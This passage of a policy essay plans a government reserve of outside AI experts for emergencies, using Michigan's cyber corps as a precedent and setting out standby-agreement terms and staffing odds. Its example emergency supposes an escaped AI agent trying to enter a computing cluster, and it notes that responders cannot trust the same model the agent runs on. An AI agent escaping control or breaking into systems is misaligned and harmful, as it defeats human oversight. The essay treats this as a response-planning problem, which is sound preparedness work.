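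Michigan has had a reserve of individual volunteers, the Michigan Cyber Civilian Corps, since 2013. It started with about 50 experts in ten teams of five, and Ohio and Wisconsin have built similar units, according to Route Fifty. But Stateline's *Michigan governor signs volunteer cyber corps bill* (2017) reports that Michigan's corps had never deployed, because the governor had never declared the required state of cyber emergency.

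Michigan Legislature's *Cyber Civilian Corps Act* (2017) lets an organisation with a cyber incident ask the state for volunteers directly. An AI reserve should be as easy to call on. If the prime minister or president has to declare an emergency first, the volunteers could spend most of the 72 hours waiting. A duty officer should be able to call out a few people on their own authority and get approval for more later.

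The corps had other problems that a larger budget might not have solved. WCMU's *State says volunteer cyber-security corps program faces “growing pains”* (2019) reports that state auditors found problems with its training and with getting volunteers to file reports on time. Lansing City Pulse's *Michigan's volunteer cyber corps expands despite critical audit report* adds that the state agreed to vet volunteers more thoroughly and admitted that it had not properly evaluated the training. The corps then had 99 members and expected to reach 120 within two months. There seems to be no public total of its call-outs since the law changed, and its size alone is weak evidence of how well it works.

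### Reservists or permanent staff

Permanent staff may be better value than any of these arrangements. They pass nearly all of the six tests by default and do useful work every day. They are also the only people likely to matter in the first hour, as the UK AISI incident in July showed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes what a much larger US CAISI might look like. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff, an emergency role and a direct line to the President. Setting it up would cost $155 million to $275 million, and running it would cost another $67 million to $155 million a year. The running cost is roughly $800,000 to $1 million a year for each technical employee, including computing and support. At that rate, the $2.7 million for a 60-person reserve would pay for about three technical employees for a year.

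A government with very few hands-on experts should hire those three first. Outside experts need someone in government who can assign them tasks, judge their work and give them access to records, and US rules also stop contractors from directing federal employees. Once an institute has a few dozen capable people, a reserve is better value than more permanent hires, because an extra specialist in how agents interact might be essential for two weeks and then underused for three years.

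### What a standby agreement has to settle

A standby agreement is a contract, signed before an emergency, that states who will come and on what terms. Both the expert and the employer should sign it, and it should be short enough for a university lawyer to approve without a committee. It has to cover eight points. The wording here is a plain-language draft for lawyers to work from.

1. Response time. "You will answer a call within 12 hours, day or night. If you accept, you will start within 72 hours of the call and stay for up to two weeks." The government needs a deadline too. Abreu Advogados, a Portuguese law firm, explains that a request to the EU Reserve can wait up to 48 hours for an answer. In the example call, that would leave one day to get everyone started.

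2. Pay. "We will pay your employer $200 for every hour you work, including training, and cover your travel and computing." Small nonprofits need this most.

3. Employer release. "Your employer will release you for up to 14 days a year, unless it is dealing with a serious attack on its own systems." The exception is a large one, but companies would insist on it, and a planner who knows about it can recruit more people from universities and nonprofits. For a lecturer, the university should also name a colleague who will take over the teaching.

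4. Liability. "We will cover claims against you and your employer, including legal fees, for work you do in good faith under our direction. We will not cover gross negligence." Michigan's law gives volunteers some protection against lawsuits and provides for reimbursing legal expenses. But the Michigan Legislature also made clear that the state is not liable to volunteers for their own injuries or damaged property. In the EU, the Commission, ENISA and the Reserve's users are not liable for damage that its services cause to third parties. An expert will want to know exactly who would pay.

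5. Confidentiality. "You will not pass on what you learn, even to your employer, until we tell you that you can." AI companies will worry about rivals seeing their technology. The government should agree the wording with the main developers in advance, along with rules for emergency access to their models. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that US CAISI build such rules on its existing voluntary agreements with developers.

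6. Conflicts of interest. "Once a year, and again when we call, you will tell us who employs you, who funds you and which AI companies you own shares in. You will not judge the conduct of a company in which you have a stake."

7. Publication. "You may publish what you learned about methods after 90 days, unless we explain in writing why that would help attackers. We will not change your findings." The government should also provide a letter describing the work for a promotion committee, since pandemic modellers often got no academic credit for confidential reports.

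8. Right to decline. "You may refuse any call without giving a reason, and this will not affect your grants." Michigan's volunteers have the same right and accept each deployment in writing. Forcing a reluctant researcher to trace an escaped agent would probably not produce good work anyway.

The conflict rule excludes the developer's own engineers from the reserve, even though they know the most about the agent. The government will still need them to explain how the agent works and help shut it down. They should do this as part of their normal jobs, while reservists check what they say.

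Engineers from a rival developer may know more than anyone else outside the company that built the agent, but that company will not want them reading its records. They could still work on tasks that don't involve those records, such as protecting a computing cluster that the agent is trying to enter.

### How many people a reserve needs

If 60 people each have a 50% chance of coming and decide independently, the chance of getting at least 20 volunteers is over 99%. But the chance of filling every place with the right specialist is only about 50%, even if the reserve has three people for each place. Raising the response rate to 70% would increase that chance to about 93%, which is a good reason to pay for retainers and employers' signatures.

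It also helps to recruit extra people for the smallest specialties. Two of the specialties have only one place each, so the reserve has three people for each of them, and all three could easily be busy. At a 50% response rate, adding two more people to each would raise the chance of filling every place from 50% to about 61%. Members who can do two of the jobs would help even more. All of these figures are too optimistic if many members have the same employer, so the office should limit how many it takes from any one company.

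AI agents now do a large share of technical work, so the example call may need fewer than 20 people. For example, a few experts with good AI tools could probably get through more records than 20 people without them. Over the next few years, a small reserve of very experienced people may be a better use of the money than a large one.

But the emergency may make those tools untrustworthy or unavailable. If the escaped agent runs on the same model the responders use, they can't safely rely on that model to determine what the agent did. The developer might also have to switch the model off. Moving to another company's model would help, but OpenAI and Anthropic models were both involved in incidents in July 2026, so the replacement might be under suspicion too.

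The reserve should therefore prepare to work with less help from AI than its members are used to. It could test a model from a different developer in advance, keep it on the reserve's own machines without internet access, and have people check a sample of the model's findings by hand. The reserve should also run at least one exercise a year without AI tools to find out which jobs its members can no longer do quickly without them.
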